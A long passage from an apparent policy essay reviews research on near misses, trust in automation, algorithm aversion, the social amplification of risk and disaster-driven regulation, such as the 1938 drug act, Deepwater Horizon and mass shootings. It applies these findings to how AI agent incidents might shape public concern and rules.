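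*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that the effect of a near miss depends on how people see it. People who saw it as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger the next time and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a home, booking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with different levels of expertise.

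Whether people take a near miss as a sign that "it held" or "it almost failed" seems to depend mainly on whether they can see signs of harm. In an experiment reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), some participants learned of an earlier near miss with no bad consequences. They were less likely to protect themselves from a hurricane than people who learned of no near miss, or of one with obvious bad consequences. Learning of the harmless near miss made them more optimistic in general, which accounted for their choices, while their appetite for risk stayed the same. In *Close encounters*, written for a general audience, Dillon says that near misses probably affect people's sense of how bad the consequences would be rather than how likely the event is.

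How people respond to a near miss depends on the person as well as the event. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* used answers from 298 people to build a ten-item questionnaire on how someone tends to interpret near misses. Scores on it predicted how people responded to a new scenario. Managers have some influence too. In research on NASA co-written by the business professor Peter Madsen and described in Design World, people recognised more near misses when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency and emphasised how much a project mattered.

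Most of these experiments used written scenarios in which participants had nothing to lose. *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019) used real money. Each of 160 participants played 18 rounds on a roulette wheel with 18 fields. One field cost an uninsured player 18 units, so the fair price of insurance was one unit. A near miss was a stop on a field next to the losing one. When people priced insurance individually, near misses had no significant effect on what they offered or asked. When they traded with each other in a market, buyers offered about a quarter of a unit more after a near miss, on an average bid of a little over two. This slight increase in caution was the opposite of the earlier finding.

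The roulette result limits the claim without refuting it. The players knew the exact odds, so they learned nothing new from a near miss, and they could see how close the wheel had come to the losing field. Someone whose agent has almost deleted a folder doesn't know the odds, and may not notice that it came close.

Evidence from real hazards is mixed too. Dillon recounts a study of the 1996 hurricane season, when people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. This false alarm played only a minor part in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached soon afterwards. *Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire* reports that after a wildfire nearly reached their homes, residents thought the risk was lower than before but planned more precautions of nine different kinds. They may not carry out all these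 plans, but the result shows that judged risk and intended behaviour can move in opposite directions.

AI agents probably have far more near misses than accidents. For example, a user stops a bad command in time, or an agent tries to delete something but lacks permission. If the team records that "the safeguards worked", the event becomes a reason to grant more autonomy. Fuller reporting of these events will not help much by itself if readers find each harmless one reassuring. A report would need to state what the agent would have destroyed and what lucky timing or setting prevented it.

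### Operators after a first failure

In John Lee and Neville Moray's *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems* (1992), volunteers ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could control the pumps by hand or leave them to an automatic controller. When the system developed a fault, their trust fell and then recovered gradually, because trust in one session depended partly on trust in the session before. A failure therefore affected trust for some time, but so did a long run of good performance before it.

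Lee and Moray suggested that operators choose between automatic and manual control by comparing their trust in the machine with their confidence in doing the job themselves. This could explain why trust can fall while use stays the same. If relying on AI erodes a user's skills, her self-confidence may fall too, and she could still trust the agent more than herself after a failure that halves her trust in it.

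People may check an automated aid more thoroughly if they have seen it fail in training. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. They compared how much information each person looked up before accepting a diagnosis with how much a proper check required. All of the participants had reason to expect that the aid could be wrong, but only some saw it fail during training. Those people checked more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis late in the experiment, the people who followed it tended to be those who had been checking least.

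With only 24 participants, the study can't show how large the benefit is or how long it lasts. It does fit the difference between a victim and a reader described earlier, since people learned less from being told that a machine can fail than from seeing it fail. A company could apply the same idea without waiting for an accident by slipping staged dangerous requests into a programmer's normal work and telling her whenever she approved one. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers measured how often people miss such requests, and regular practice with feedback might make them miss fewer.

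### Algorithm aversion

In the experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people lost confidence in a statistical model faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake. Participants bet on either the model or the human in tasks such as predicting how well students would do in a business school. Those who had first watched the model make forecasts, including its errors, were less willing to bet on it than those who had not, even when they had also seen it beat the human.

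Later work narrowed the finding that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, which had seemed to support the idea that incidents restrain autonomy. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Their participants had not watched the algorithm fail, so the two results are compatible, and aversion may begin only once people see mistakes. Similarly, Berger, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Watch Me Improve*, found that people relied equally on unfamiliar human and algorithmic advisers until they saw the advisers make mistakes. Showing that the adviser could learn offset the loss of reliance.

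These experiments are also more likely to produce aversion than daily work with an agent. Forecasting errors are easy to see because every forecast is eventually checked against the true answer, whereas a flaw in an agent's code can stay hidden for months. Participants could abandon the model by choosing the other option on a screen, but a programmer who abandons her agent takes on hours of extra work.

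Even a small amount of control can make people accept an algorithm they know to be imperfect. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that participants were much more likely to use a model if they could adjust its forecasts, even when they could change each forecast only slightly. An approval prompt gives users similar control over an agent. A supplier that responded to an incident by adding a confirmation step and announcing an improved model would be offering both things that restored people's willingness to rely on algorithms in these experiments, even if the agent were no safer.

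## How news of an incident grows or fades: the social amplification of risk

Most of the experiments described so far involved people who saw a failure themselves or read a researcher's account of one. News of a real accident usually reaches the public through company spokesmen, journalists, campaigners and friends, who choose whether to pass it on and how to describe it. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposed a framework for tracing this process, to explain why some accidents that experts consider minor cause great alarm and heavy costs, while some serious dangers trouble hardly anyone. Amplification is the growth of concern as news spreads, and attenuation is its weakening.

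### From an event to its consequences

The process starts with a risk event. Kasperson and colleagues include accidents, routine releases of a pollutant, the discovery of contamination and reports that people have been exposed to something harmful. By this definition, a deleted database and a company's published account of its own agents misbehaving are both risk events.

News of the event travels as signals, and one message can carry several kinds. A message about a factory might contain a fact (how much of a pollutant it emits), an inference (that this amount threatens people's health) and a value judgement (an objection that it exceeds the allowed level). A phrase such as "big business" adds a symbol. Kasperson and colleagues thought that adding or deleting symbols might be the most powerful single way to change a message. Describing an AI agent as "rogue" instead of "misconfigured" would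 be such a change.

Amplification stations are the people and institutions that pass signals on. They include the scientists who assess a risk, regulators, news media, campaign groups, opinion leaders and circles of friends. Everyone who hears the news is also a station. A station can alter a message twice, first by taking in only part of it and then by rewriting it for a new audience.

This filtering can begin before journalists are involved. In 1984, amid intense public concern about contaminated food and groundwater, the US Environmental Protection Agency acted on ethylene dibromide (EDB), a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. The agency concentrated on exposure through food and groundwater, although it knew that leaded petrol also exposed many people to EDB through the air. Politicians, reporters and the public therefore heard from the start about cancer risks from food and water,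 but not from air.

People then interpret what they hear, using mental shortcuts such as availability, comparing the risk with their values and checking their view against those of friends and colleagues. They decide whether to tolerate the risk or do something about it, such as joining a protest or avoiding a product. Their actions have secondary effects, including lost sales, lower house prices, higher insurance premiums and new regulation. People react to these effects too, which can start the process again.

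Kasperson and colleagues compared the spread of these effects to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. In one case, Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. French cheesemakers were at first pleased, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, then fell by more than 25%. A place or product can also acquire a stigma, a lasting association with images such as waste or poison that leads people to avoid it.

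Ripple effects can reach a different technology. *The social amplification of risk framework: New perspectives* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) describes workshops in which members of the British public discussed ways of removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. Participants distrusted assurances that these methods were safe because of the earlier dispute over fracking for gas, about which "they told us it was safe".

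### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open in a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut the flow of cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Very little radioactivity escaped. Kasperson and colleagues judged that the accident was unlikely to kill anyone, yet ranked it among the costliest in American history for society as a whole.

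The public received many alarming messages over the following days. According to one, a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor could explode within two days, blow the head off the reactor and release radioactive material. The reactor vessel held too little oxygen for an explosion, but the report frightened people near the plant and around the world. The sociologist Allan Mazur later argued that the quantity of coverage had itself shaped the issue.

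Kasperson and colleagues expect four properties of information to affect concern: its volume, how dramatic it is, whether experts dispute it, and its symbolic associations. News of Three Mile Island had at least the first two. Disputes among experts make people doubt that anyone understands the danger. An example of a symbolic association is the mushroom cloud that nuclear energy brings to mind.

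The governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles of the plant to leave, and well over 100,000 people left the area in response to what they heard. Opposition to nuclear power grew. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US regulator, then demanded better equipment, operator training and emergency planning. It also expanded a programme that stationed its own inspectors at plants, and the industry created a body to set standards and inspect its members. These changes stayed in place after the alarm and the news coverage died down.

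The accident also devastated the company that owned the plant, and reactors around the world ran less. Operators shut reactors down and restarted them more often for safety checks, which may have added to the danger because these are by far the riskiest phases of operation. But the accident wasn't the only cause of the American nuclear industry's decline. Utilities had begun cancelling reactor orders several years earlier, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly.

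Kasperson and colleagues used the idea of signal value, which their co-author Paul Slovic had set out in 1987, to explain why the Three Mile Island accident had such large effects despite doing so little physical harm. An event's signal value is the degree to which people take it as a sign of further and worse events, regardless of the harm it did. A train crash that kills many people may disturb few beyond their families and friends, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can cause great concern if it suggests that the people in charge don't understand the technology or can't control it. At Three Mile Island, trained operators had lost control of a reactor without understanding why, and the same could presumably happen elsewhere.

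An event can have high signal value without any physical accident. When a regulator or company official resigns for reasons of conscience, the public may conclude that managers are hiding something. And if regulators announce that a contaminant in the water is a very low risk compared with others, people may decide that the regulators don't care about those who will be harmed.

Signal value is therefore another reason to expect less alarm from each repeated failure of AI agents. Alarm could then fall while total damage rises, because companies would be running more agents and giving them more to do.

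### Hazards that stay quiet

The same stations can also weaken concern about a risk. Kasperson and colleagues give the examples of radon gas in homes, smoking, driving without a seat belt, and aflatoxins, cancer-causing substances found in peanut butter. They thought some weakening was indispensable, because people face too many risks to worry about them all. It becomes dangerous when it leads people to ignore a serious hazard. Direct experience can have this effect, as when years of safe driving reassure people.

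The American opioid crisis shows how harmful attenuation can be. A study summarised by Kasperson, Webler and colleagues found that the public reacted little to growing signs of trouble before 2011, which allowed the crisis to become a national emergency. Trust in those responsible can also weaken people's response. Bearth and Siegrist cite a review of research on natural hazards, such as floods and earthquakes, which found that people who trusted public authorities more were less willing to take precautions themselves. Similarly, people who use an AI agent may see less need for their own safeguards if they trust the supplier's.

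In a 1991 essay called *Hidden Hazards*, Roger and Jeanne Kasperson asked why some dangers escape attention for so long. They described five kinds:

- **Global elusive hazards** build up slowly and across borders, so their effects are spread out and late.
- **Ideological hazards** are hard to see because they are bound up with beliefs or benefits that a society prizes.
- **Marginal hazards** fall on people at the edges of society, far from those with influence.
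- **Amplification-driven hazards** have secondary effects that ordinary risk assessment misses, and these can grow before anyone intervenes.
- **Value-threatening hazards** change institutions and ways of life faster than society can adapt.

Autonomy creep has features of several of these, since its benefits are immediate and it changes how people work before employers have settled on rules for it. Journalists also have no single event to report. A salient incident could give them one, but their coverage might then focus on the failure and miss the long series of permissions that made it possible.

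### What predicts the reaction

Renn and colleagues (1992) argued in *The social amplification of risk: theoretical foundations and empirical applications* that research on individual psychology could not explain why people attend to some features of a risk and ignore others, and that it left out differences between societies and cultures. To test an alternative, researchers had to measure each event's harm, news coverage, people's reactions and wider effects separately, across many events.

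Burns, Slovic and colleagues (1993), in *Incorporating Structural Models Into Research on the Social Amplification of Risk*, studied 108 events, including accidents, pollution and reports of possible dangers, which they found through the New York Times index. Almost all took place in North America between 1976 and 1987. Three scientists rated each event's physical consequences, and the researchers used a news database to measure how much follow-up coverage it received. Students read a very short summary of each event, then rated how badly such risks seemed to be managed, how much danger similar events posed to other people and how willing they themselves would be to act. Twelve specialists in fields such as law and journalism estimated each event's political and economic impact.

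A statistical model then estimated how strongly each of these measures influenced the others. The coefficient from media coverage to impact was 0.32, meaning that an event with coverage one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) above average tended to have an impact 0.32 standard deviations above average, other things being equal. The coefficient from public response to impact was larger, at 0.50.

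The scale of an event, meaning the number of people and the area exposed to harm, affected its impact by three indirect routes:

| Route from scale to impact | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Through media coverage | 0.35 × 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Through public response | 0.44 × 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Through perceived future risk, then public response | 0.66 × 0.24 × 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Total | | 0.41 |

The number of casualties had no detectable direct effect on public response. On a scale from 0 to 8, students' willingness to act averaged 1.15 after a van and a pickup truck collided, killing five people. It averaged 5.08 after a report that pancake mixes and other foods contained high levels of EDB, the fumigant that the Environmental Protection Agency had assessed. The belief that managers were incompetent influenced public response almost as strongly as the event's scale did, and it influenced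 the overall impact more than casualties did.

A company may therefore limit alarm by being open about a problem. A manufacturer's voluntary recall of candy bars after tests had found salmonella was among the events that suggested the least mismanagement. An AI company might likewise calm the public by promptly disclosing its agent's failure.

The finding about casualties is weak evidence of how people react to mass deaths, because most of the events caused few injuries or deaths, with an average rating of 1.71 on a nine-point scale. The students also reported what they would do rather than their actual behavior. Many of them may have read nothing about the event except the summary, so Burns and colleagues couldn't test whether news coverage changes how people see a risk, which is central to the framework. When they repeated the study with new students and specialists, the main conclusions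 held, though many coefficients changed.

*Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes British research on news coverage of genetically modified food. A burst of coverage raised people's estimates of the risk and lowered their estimates of the benefit. The rise in perceived risk was a spike that faded as the coverage declined, but perceived benefit stayed low for at least a year. An incident that makes people doubt whether AI agents are useful may therefore restrain the agents for longer than one that only makes people afraid.

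Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025), in *Media amplification under the floodlight*, collected 271,854 American news articles about risk, published between January 2000 and July 2021. Studies of a single accident can't show how unusual its coverage was. Each article in the collection contained the word "risk" and at least one related word, such as "harm" or "security". The researchers looked for signal events, which they defined as related stories causing at least two days of unusually heavy coverage within 30 days.

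Only 14 events qualified in more than two decades, and they accounted for about 3% of the articles. They included the Iraq war, Hurricane Katrina, the financial crisis and Fukushima. Coverage lasted 40 days on average, ranging from two days for tensions between the United States and North Korea to 169 days for the effect of COVID-19 on sport and entertainment. Neither swine flu in 2009 nor Ebola in 2014 qualified.

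The only signal event in technology news was the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Large data breaches at companies such as Yahoo and Equifax received more moderate coverage. Those breaches probably resemble most failures by AI agents more closely than Columbia does, because they harm many people slightly and leave little to photograph. News coverage alone can't show how worried people were, and this method would miss stories that described a danger without using the word "risk".

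Attention to one risk can also displace attention to others. When COVID-19 arrived, coverage of the opioid crisis and of women's health fell, although neither problem had gone away. An AI incident could get little attention because it happened in the same week as a war or a market crash. The reaction to an incident is therefore hard to predict from the incident alone.

### Amplified compared with what?

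Calling a risk amplified seems to imply that there was a correct level of concern to begin with. Arie Rip and Steve Rayner raised this problem in 1988 replies to the original paper. *It was like the Titanic* (2019), a blog post from the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research centre, restates it by asking whether an amplified risk is "louder or riskier". If "amplified" means louder, no scale shows how much media coverage is too much. If it means riskier, "attenuation" is a misleading name for the opposite, because ignoring a danger can also make it worse. Few people were paying attention to Grenfell Tower in London before the fire, but that did not make the building any safer.

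Kasperson and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They denied that there is a "true" risk that society distorts, and argued that strong public reactions can correct technical assessments that leave out fairness, trust and the wider consequences of an accident. But they also introduced their subject by asking why risks that experts rate as minor cause so much concern, which implicitly treats expert opinion as the standard.

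Bearth and Siegrist go further, arguing that the framework implies somebody knows the right level of concern and that the public should trust this person. One proposed remedy is to stop assuming a right level and study how groups with different views of a risk judge each other's reactions. This suits AI, because experts disagree widely about how dangerous it is. Researchers can still compare the attention two incidents received, or the attention one incident received at different times, without deciding how much attention an incident deserves.

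The framework also explains reactions after the event more easily than it predicts them. American newspapers presented Fukushima mainly as an isolated natural disaster, while German newspapers discussed alternative energy sources and what the accident meant for policy. Germany then sped up its withdrawal from nuclear power. The framework can describe the American reaction as attenuation and the German one as amplification, but it gives no rule for predicting which would occur in each country. Bearth and Siegrist add that different coverage may reflect attitudes each country already held, so it isn't clear how far the newspapers caused the difference in reactions.

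Bearth and Siegrist conclude that the framework as a whole cannot be tested, because it relies on metaphors and on many factors that influence one another. Kasperson, Webler and colleagues reply that a framework, unlike a theory, can be useful for organising evidence and suggesting hypotheses even if it predicts nothing. That is a fair reply, and Burns and colleagues did test some of those hypotheses. But anyone who uses the framework to forecast the effects of an AI incident is relying on particular findings like theirs, not on the framework itself. Research on the opioid crisis also found that the framework gives too little weight to money, which matters for AI because its sellers and users both profit from giving it more autonomy.

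Since 1988, social media has changed the stations that relay news of a risk. Platforms' algorithms now do part of the selection that editors used to do, promoting some messages and burying others. In experiments, a message passed along a chain of ten people became shorter and less accurate. The same platform can also strengthen concern among one audience and weaken it among another. People who already distrust AI may therefore hear about an agent's failure for weeks, while programmers who use agents every day may see only a joke about it.

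### Features that should make an incident grow or fade

Burns and colleagues found direct support for the importance of two of the features below, exposure and perceived management. Kasperson and colleagues proposed most of the others, and the evidence for them comes mainly from individual cases.

| Feature | Concern should grow if | Concern should fade if |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | many people could suffer the same harm | the harm seems confined to one owner or company |
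| Management | those in charge seem incompetent or secretive | they appear to have found and fixed the problem |
| Familiarity | the technology seems new or poorly understood | people see such failures as ordinary |
| Coverage | many sources repeat the story | it appears once, or a bigger story displaces it |
| Dispute | experts contradict each other in public | experts agree that the danger is over |
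| Drama and symbols | the story has striking images or recalls an old fear | the account is dry and technical |
| Organised groups | campaigners or politicians take up the issue | the victims are scattered or have little influence |

By these measures, news of Alexey Grigorev's deleted database was likely to fade. The loss was his own and temporary, and he blamed himself before anyone could argue about fault. If an agent caused the same failure at hundreds of companies, and its maker and outside experts publicly disagreed about the cause, the incident would have much higher signal value, even if every company recovered its data.

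## When accidents lead to new rules

An incident with high signal value can hold the public's attention for weeks without changing the law. The accidents that do change the law share several features that have little to do with the accidents themselves.

### From event to law

Political scientists call an accident that pushes an issue up the political agenda a focusing event. John Kingdon popularised the term in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), applying it to disasters, powerful symbols and even a politician's personal experience. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) narrowed it to events that are sudden and fairly rare, that do harm or suggest that greater harm is possible, and whose harm falls mainly on a particular place or group. Officials and the public must also learn of the event at about the same time, so that neither government nor industry can settle on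 a reassuring account first. Birkland (2018) still considered Kingdon's original version too broad.

AI autonomy expands too gradually to be a focusing event. An AI agent's failure could be one, but probably not if the agent's developer discloses it months later in a technical report.

Kingdon argues that problems, proposals and politics develop separately, and that new law becomes likely in the short periods when they come together. A focusing event draws attention to the problem. Someone must also have a proposal ready, since drafting a workable law can take years and attention may last only weeks. Organised advocates then have to persuade legislators that the proposal would have prevented the accident, and the event gives them better arguments. The politics must also be favourable, for example because there is a sympathetic majority or because resisting has become too politically damaging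 for an opponent. Disasters create pressure to "do something", as Birkland (2009) puts it, but that pressure doesn't determine which measures are adopted.

Two of Birkland's cases show how politics affects the response to an accident. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, public outrage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill law. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident had less concrete results because its effects were hard to see and the two sides in the nuclear power debate were already far apart.

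### A poisonous medicine

In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company, a Tennessee drug maker, reported that customers in the southern states wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide. This new drug worked well against streptococcal infections, and patients had used it safely as a tablet and a powder. The company's chief chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting solvent. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the mixture killed more than 100 people in 15 states that September and October. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* gives the toll as 71 adults and 34 children.

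Selling an untested medicine was legal at the time. The FDA could seize Massengill's Elixir Sulfanilamide only because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this product had none, which made its label false. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the deaths. It required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

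Work on the 1938 act had begun long before anyone took the elixir, so this is not a simple case of a disaster producing a law. Carpenter and Sin (2007), who study the act in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, call that kind of account the "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event angers the public and the outcry pushes politicians to regulate. They note that scholars now treat this narrative as commonplace.

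Senator Royal Copeland introduced the first version of the bill in 1933, and Congress finished work on its descendant five years and a day later, according to Cavers's *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. During that time, Cavers writes, there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would pass. Supporters were fighting to stop Congress from removing provisions they thought essential. The FDA had wanted a new law since Roosevelt's election, and journalists and consumer groups helped it, according to *Part II*, the agency's history of the act. After the deaths, mothers of young victims wrote to Roosevelt and women's organisations rallied behind the bill, according to the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group.

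The disaster therefore probably accounts for much of the act, but not all of it. Without the deaths, Congress would probably have passed a weaker law, and perhaps later. The requirement to prove drugs safe before sale, which became the act's most important drug provision, entered the bill only after the deaths.

### A collision over the Grand Canyon

On the morning of 30 June 1956, a TWA Super Constellation bound for Kansas City and a United DC-7 bound for Chicago left Los Angeles three minutes apart. Ninety minutes later they collided at 21,000 feet over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. It was then the deadliest accident in American commercial aviation.

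Both crews were flying outside the controlled airways, where pilots had to see and avoid each other. A controller in Salt Lake City had reports that the two planes expected to cross the same line at the same minute and altitude. He didn't warn them, and his job didn't require him to. The pilots had probably been flying around clouds, possibly to give their passengers a better view of the canyon.

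Here too, reform had already begun. In February 1956 President Dwight Eisenhower had appointed Edward Curtis, a former air force general, to plan the country's air traffic system. In May 1957 Curtis recommended an independent federal aviation agency, but that summer Congress created only a temporary board to modernise air traffic control. On 21 April 1958 a United airliner and an air force jet collided near Las Vegas, killing 49 people. On 20 May another military jet hit an airliner over Maryland, killing 12. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill for the new agency the next day, and Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August.

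The Grand Canyon collision alone did not lead to the law within two years. Congress passed it within months of the two later collisions, perhaps because Curtis's plan was ready by then and both of those collisions involved military aircraft, which the civilian authorities did not control. Airlines were also about to introduce passenger jets, which would make it even harder for pilots to see each other in time. A series of similar accidents can prompt a stronger response from a legislature each time, because legislators can return to a proposal from one accident after the next one happens.

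### An oil spill that reorganised an agency

On 20 April 2010 a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed from the well for 87 days in the largest marine oil spill in American history. The spill received heavy news coverage, including live video of the leaking well, and BP was an obvious target for blame.

The Obama administration quickly suspended deepwater drilling for several months and broke up the Minerals Management Service, which had leased offshore tracts, collected the royalties and policed safety. Separate bodies took over these jobs, so rig inspectors no longer worked alongside the officials who collected the royalties. New rules that October required independent checks on well designs and on blowout preventers, the valves meant to seal a well in an emergency. A fuller rule on controlling wells followed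 in 2016.

Congress did much less. In July 2010 the House passed a bill to remove the $75 million limit on an oil company's liability for spill damages, but the Senate never voted on it. A 2012 law sent most of the fines to the Gulf states for restoration, without changing how companies drill. Supporters of reform faced two obstacles, since the Exxon Valdez spill had already led to an oil spill law and the Gulf states depended on the industry for jobs. In the talk *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, Balleisen (2014) asked whether the response had been limited or cosmetic. Splitting the agency was more than cosmetic, since it removed a conflict of interest. But a later administration can rewrite an agency's rules without Congress, which makes them less secure than a statute.

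### A derailment and a stalled bill

A Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, on 3 February 2023. A wheel bearing had overheated and failed, and 38 cars left the track, according to Progressive Railroading's *Rail safety a top concern at House subcommittee hearing*. Eleven of them carried hazardous materials. Days later, local authorities had toxic chemicals from five tank cars released and burned because they feared an explosion, and a black cloud rose over the town. Nobody died, but the images spread around the world.

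Congress did not pass the rail safety bill that followed the derailment, though political conditions seemed ideal. Ohio's senators, the Democrat Sherrod Brown and the Republican JD Vance, introduced it within a month of the accident. A Senate committee approved it in May 2023, but the full Senate never voted on it before that Congress ended. A third version, introduced in February 2026, would require two-person crews and trackside detectors that spot overheating parts, and would tighten the rules for trains carrying hazardous materials.

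By then the alarm had long faded, yet the bill did better than before. Vance had become vice president, and in August 2025 the head of a rail union asked him to help revive the effort, by the union's own account (BLET, 2026). In May 2026, after President Trump endorsed the measure, a House committee voted 55 to 11 to add it to a large transport bill. The measure still had opponents, and Progressive Railroading reported that a coalition of free-market groups wrote against it.

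The next obstacle was procedural. In July the transport secretary asked Congress to attach the rail safety measure to a short extension of existing transport programmes if the large bill wasn't ready. Ogozalek and Marquette (2026), in *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language to any highway bill extension*, reported that the chair of one of the Senate committees involved was leaning against this. Congress passed an extension lasting until 11 December and left the large bill unfinished. The full House had not debated or voted on that bill by 6 November, and Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, thought it unlikely to do either before the new Congress began in January. The Democrat expected to lead the House committee wants to use the bill as the starting point for a new one, so the rail measure may survive in some form.

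The East Palestine derailment had public attention, a proposed law, advocates and support from both parties, but almost four years later no law had passed. The Federal Railroad Administration did issue its own two-person crew rule in April 2024. The bill's history also suggests that a law can come after public alarm has faded, since the 2026 committee vote owed more to a union and a vice president with a personal stake in the bill than to public fear.

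### One accident, many governments

It is hard to tell how much an accident contributes to a law when each accident happens in a different country and decade. Fukushima helps because many governments faced the same accident at once. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Japanese plant, and three reactors melted down.

Within days of the Fukushima accident, the German government ordered the country's oldest reactors shut for three months. In June its parliament voted 513 to 79 to close those permanently and to shut the other nine in stages by the end of 2022. The last three stopped in April 2023. But Germany had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and Angela Merkel's government had loosened it only in late 2010, when it extended the reactors' lives by an average of twelve years. After the accident, Merkel could largely return to a plan that many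 Germans already supported. The Greens, who had opposed nuclear power for decades, also won control of the state government of Baden-Württemberg for the first time in an election two weeks after the accident.

After Fukushima, governments committed to nuclear power mostly tightened safety and continued. France required extra emergency equipment at its plants and set up a rapid response force. Britain's chief nuclear inspector found no reason to curtail the country's reactors, and the government approved a new plant at Hinkley Point in 2016. In the United States, regulators ordered operators to prepare for a long loss of power. In February 2012 they also voted four to one to license two new reactors in Georgia, over the objection of their chairman, who thought the licence should bind the company to make the changes prompted by Fukushima. China stopped approving new plants for about nineteen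 months and then resumed. It had about a dozen operating reactors in 2011 and more than fifty by 2023.

The same accident therefore led to closure in Germany, a pause in China, and modifications in France and the United States. Each country's existing policy predicts its response far better than any feature of the accident does, just as earlier attitudes predicted how individual Swiss citizens reacted. Japan closed all its reactors for a time but began restarting them in 2015 under a new regulator, so even closeness to the harm did not lead to a permanent shutdown of them all.

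An AI incident would probably divide governments in a similar way. Those already preparing a strict bill would cite the incident when passing it, and those that saw AI mainly as an economic opportunity would ask companies to fix the problem.

### Mass shootings and state gun laws

To measure how much an average event changes the law, a researcher can't rely on case studies and has to collect all events of one kind, including those that led to nothing. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) does this for American mass shootings between 1989 and 2014. The researchers counted shootings that killed at least four people other than the attacker, excluding gang violence, other crimes and family killings. They also collected 20,409 firearm bills and 3,199 firearm laws from all fifty states.

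Luca and colleagues compared the change in a state's gun legislation after a shooting with the change in other states over the same period. National trends affect both groups and cancel out. The comparison works only if shootings don't happen at times when a state was about to change its laws anyway. They checked whether 32 economic, demographic and policy variables predicted shootings, and only unemployment did. High unemployment went with fewer gun bills, so it could not explain an increase.

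On average, a mass shooting led to 15% more firearm bills, or about 2.4 extra, in the state where it happened in the following year. Mass shootings caused only 0.13% of gun deaths. By a rough estimate, one death in a mass shooting had as much effect on the number of bills as about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides. Each extra hour of gun coverage on the national evening news after a shooting was associated with 13% more bills, but deadlier shootings also got more coverage, so the effects of coverage and deaths are hard to separate.

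What became law depended on which party controlled the legislature.

| Year after a mass shooting | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Firearm bills introduced | 48% more | 11% more (not statistically significant) |
| Firearm laws enacted | 32% more | 7% more (not statistically significant) |
| Laws loosening restrictions | 115% more | fewer (not statistically significant) |
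| Laws tightening restrictions | no significant change | no significant change |

Mass shootings thus had their clearest legal effect in states with Republican legislatures, where they led to looser gun laws. Many Republican voters believe that armed citizens can stop an attacker, so a shooting strengthened their case for more guns. Supporters of gun rights were also much better organised. Gun-control groups had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association.

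The findings on tightening are less certain. Luca and colleagues paid two people to classify each law from a summary, and the two disagreed on 48% of the laws. The analysis of direction used only the 37% that both readers marked as tightening or both marked as loosening. The estimates for tightening were imprecise, so a moderate increase is possible. Shootings that killed ten or more people led to more tightening under both parties, but this result is based on only eleven cases. The method can't detect a reaction that happens in every state at once. In 2018, outside the period studied, 17 people died in a shooting at a high school in Parkland, Florida. The state then raised the age for buying a rifle and later let more teachers carry guns.

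The same reversal could happen with AI. An incident in which a person approved a disastrous command could support a call for closer human review, or for removing the tired human from the process. Anthropic's experiment, in which most paid testers approved a dangerous command, supported the second response, and the company replaced many approvals with an automatic check. If companies that sell agents are better organised than the people who want to restrict agents, attention to an incident may not by itself lead to restrictions.

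### Kinds of regulatory change

Asking only whether a rule followed an accident hides large differences between rules. *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) examines ten historical cases of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. It finds responses ranging from cosmetic changes that disguise inaction to stronger incentives for companies, more transparency, reorganised government agencies and tighter standards. After Deepwater Horizon, the United States both reorganised an agency and tightened standards. After Fukushima, Germany went further than any of these responses by phasing out nuclear power.

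Balleisen's 2014 talk listed conditions that make a significant change more likely than a cosmetic one:

- The government had already invested effort in a reform that opponents had blocked.
- The harm was severe, with identifiable villains and victims.
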